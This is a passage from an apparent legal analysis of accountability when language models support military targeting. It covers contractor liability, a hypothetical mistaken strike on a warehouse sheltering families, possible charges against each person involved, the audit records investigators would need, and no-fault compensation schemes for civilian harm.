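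Anthropic could not directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude, so it is hard to prove that the company knew how Claude was used. Better monitoring would help a supplier detect dangerous uses, but would also expose the supplier to liability if it detected them and did nothing. A state that wants suppliers to look for faults therefore needs to require monitoring by contract.

Civil claims may also fail to make the contractor pay. Crootof (2026) writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the US government indemnifies military contractors against product liability, so taxpayers, troops and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects. Contractors can also invoke the defence the US Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. It protects the maker of defective military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications,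 the equipment met them, and the maker warned the government of any dangers known to the maker but not to the government.

Under those conditions, a company that hid bad test results would have trouble using the defence, as might one that sold a general-purpose model without detailed government specifications. But foreign victims would still have to bring the case in an American court, show that the defect caused the strike, and obtain evidence that the government may classify.

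### One mistaken strike, five people

Suppose an army uses a language model to write target files. One file describes a cold-storage warehouse on the edge of a town as an "active rocket depot". The photograph behind this claim is two years old, and a report from last month mentions displaced families sleeping there. The model leaves out both the photograph's date and the newer report.

A contractor who configured the software for the army had cut the summaries to four lines because planners complained about their length. Nobody tested the change. The supplier had already warned the defence ministry that short summaries often omit dates. The analyst has six minutes and doesn't open the sources. The lawyer reads only the summary and an estimate that no civilians will die. The commander approves this target along with 40 others, and 19 civilians die.

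| Person | Possible charges | What a prosecutor or claimant would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Reckless attack on civilians; dereliction of duty | Evidence that the analyst suspected civilians were there. Dereliction is plausible if orders required opening the sources. |
| Lawyer | Aiding an unlawful attack; dereliction of duty | Knowledge of a likely crime, and proof that the advice affected the decision |
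| Commander | Reckless attack on civilians; command responsibility; dereliction of duty | Awareness of the risk, and a subordinate's crime for command responsibility |
| Configurer | Aiding an unlawful attack; negligent homicide under some national laws | Knowledge of any strike, and proof that longer summaries would have prevented this one |
| Supplier | Complicity by executives; a civil claim against the company | Knowledge of a crime. The warning to the ministry also helps the company's defence. |

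On these facts, probably nobody has committed a war crime, but the state very likely breached the customary duty to take feasible precautions. Its own files contained the newer report, and reading it before the strike was practically possible because the target was a building that could not move. There is therefore no accountability gap in the strict sense, although the families may see little difference if the state refuses to answer their claim.

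Small changes to these facts would alter the result. If the analyst had read the report about the families and approved the file to meet a quota, the analyst would have accepted the risk of killing them. If the commander knew that analysts did this regularly, command responsibility would be a serious possibility. If the supplier had concealed its test results, it could lose its defence to a civil claim, but concealment alone would not prove complicity in a war crime.

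Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, warns against blaming whoever was closest to the machine. As aircraft became more automated, investigators often kept blaming pilots for failures caused by the wider system. The analyst here is the easiest person to discipline, but other people set the six-minute limit and shortened the summary. Punishing only the analyst would leave both problems in place for the next target.

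### No law, no proof or no enforcement

People who use software that recommends targets keep their legal duties. Those who complain of an "accountability gap" may mean that no law applies, which is mostly wrong for software that advises. They are right about some accidents, because an honest mistake made after taking all feasible precautions may breach no rule.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, to whom Bo was replying, argues that such accidents already happen without machines. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank is not a war criminal. Heller thinks autonomous weapons raise an accountability problem only if they widen the existing accountability gap. Bo answers that this gap is not inevitable, and that armies often use the word "mistake" to hide failures in the targeting process. Heller is right that acquitting a soldier who made an honest mistake is not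 a defect in the law, but a fair comparison has to count total unexplained deaths as well as the error rate per strike.

A different complaint is that the law applies but nobody can prove a breach. Blanchard and Bruun say this is because the outputs of complex models are hard to explain and many people shape a system between its design and its use. Decision support makes proof harder still because it can affect a decision early in the targeting cycle, long before anyone orders a strike. Secrecy adds to these problems for outsiders. But unlike a conversation between two officers, a software system can record each step automatically.

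Finally, the evidence may exist but nobody may act on it. Bo found in May 2025 that no court had yet tried anyone for a war crime involving AI-enabled targeting. But weak enforcement is older than these tools. After a 2019 American strike in Baghuz, Syria, killed dozens of people, the ground unit that had ordered it also assessed the civilian casualties. New rules on AI would not stop units from investigating their own strikes. Hathaway and Khan, drawing on military assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties, also criticise incomplete strike logs and investigators' failure to obtain public information.

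Customary law requires states to investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their forces and, where appropriate, to prosecute. Commanders must also act on allegations against their subordinates. When it is unclear whether a strike was a crime or a mistake, investigators need access to the evidence to decide, so calling it an accident at the outset defeats the purpose of investigating. Hathaway, who alone wrote the reform proposals in a joint article with Khan, doubts that more prosecutions would fix faulty systems and would put more weight on a state's duty to correct the causes of repeated mistakes. That duty fits software well because one bad setting can affect thousands of files.

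### Records that would make responsibility provable

No treaty says which data a targeting system must keep, but an investigator would need at least these records.

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Prompts and standing instructions | Whether someone asked for a search, a recommendation or a justification for a decision already made |
| The full output and what appeared on screen | What each reviewer knew, and whether the screen hid a warning |
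| Sources with their observation dates | Whether newer or contradictory information was available |
| Reviewers' actions and the time of each | Who opened which source, for how long, and what they changed or rejected |
| Model version, settings and a copy of the data | Whether the fault can be reproduced and whether earlier tests had revealed it |

The last row matters because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. In the cold-store case, investigators could run the original request 100 times on the same model version and data. If the model dropped the date 60 times, even a brief test before the change would probably have exposed the fault. If it dropped the date once, a test of 50 similar files would have had only about a 40% chance of exposing the fault, and the configurer's failure to test would matter less. Investigators can't make this comparison if the supplier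 has deleted that version.

Logs can mislead too. A click on "reviewed" doesn't prove that anyone read the file, and a document may have been open while the analyst was away. Bo mentions blockchain-based audit trails to make records harder to alter. A simpler safeguard would be to send a sealed copy to an inspector outside the unit as soon as someone approves a target. Armed forces have good reason to keep informants' names from the public, but that doesn't justify destroying the records or withholding them from an investigator with security clearance. The records could also exonerate an officer who made every check that time allowed.

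### Compensation without proof of a crime

Even perfect records would leave some victims without a claim. Reisman, in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, gives the example of a platoon that paralyses a local woman during a lawful operation. The soldiers broke no rule, so their state owes her nothing.

Rebecca Crootof has proposed a remedy for "war torts", modelled on peacetime civil claims for accidents. Crootof (2016) developed the idea for autonomous weapons, whose actions might look like war crimes even though nobody had acted intentionally or recklessly. Crootof (2022) extended it to all weapons and proposed making states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict. War crimes prosecutions would continue. Victims could apply to an international claims commission, a compensation fund or a domestic court, depending on what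 states agreed to create.

Crootof expects compensation to encourage care as well as help victims. Suppose an extra check costs $2,000 per target, or $2 million for 1,000 targets, and prevents ten mistaken strikes. If the state would have paid $500,000 for each of those strikes, the check saves it $5 million in compensation. If the state pays only when victims prove a breach, and one claim in ten succeeds, the expected saving falls to $500,000. That is less than the check costs, so a government that looked only at its budget would skip it.

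However, governments don't plan wars only by budget, and a cruise missile can cost more than the compensation in this example. The commander who skips the check doesn't pay that compensation, and a rich state might come to regard it as a fee for carelessness. Crootof would keep criminal law in place to guard against this, but that helps little where nobody prosecutes. Publishing each award with the cause of the strike would put more pressure on a command than a payment from the treasury would.

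Attackers would also object to paying compensation for civilians whom the enemy had deliberately placed beside a military target. A scheme could divide the cost between the two sides, but collecting an armed group's share would be difficult. Fraud would be another problem in places investigators can't reach, and strict document requirements would exclude families whose papers burned with their homes.

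The main obstacle is getting states to consent, since *Compensation for civilian casualties in armed conflicts and theory of liability* notes that they are reluctant to admit legal liability for damage in war. The US law on claims by foreign civilians excludes harm from combat, which leaves condolence payments that a commander can refuse. A no-fault scheme would at least remove the need to admit liability. The settlement over Iran Air Flight 655 suggests that removing this need can make payment easier, although the families waited almost eight years and Iran first had to find a court where it could sue.
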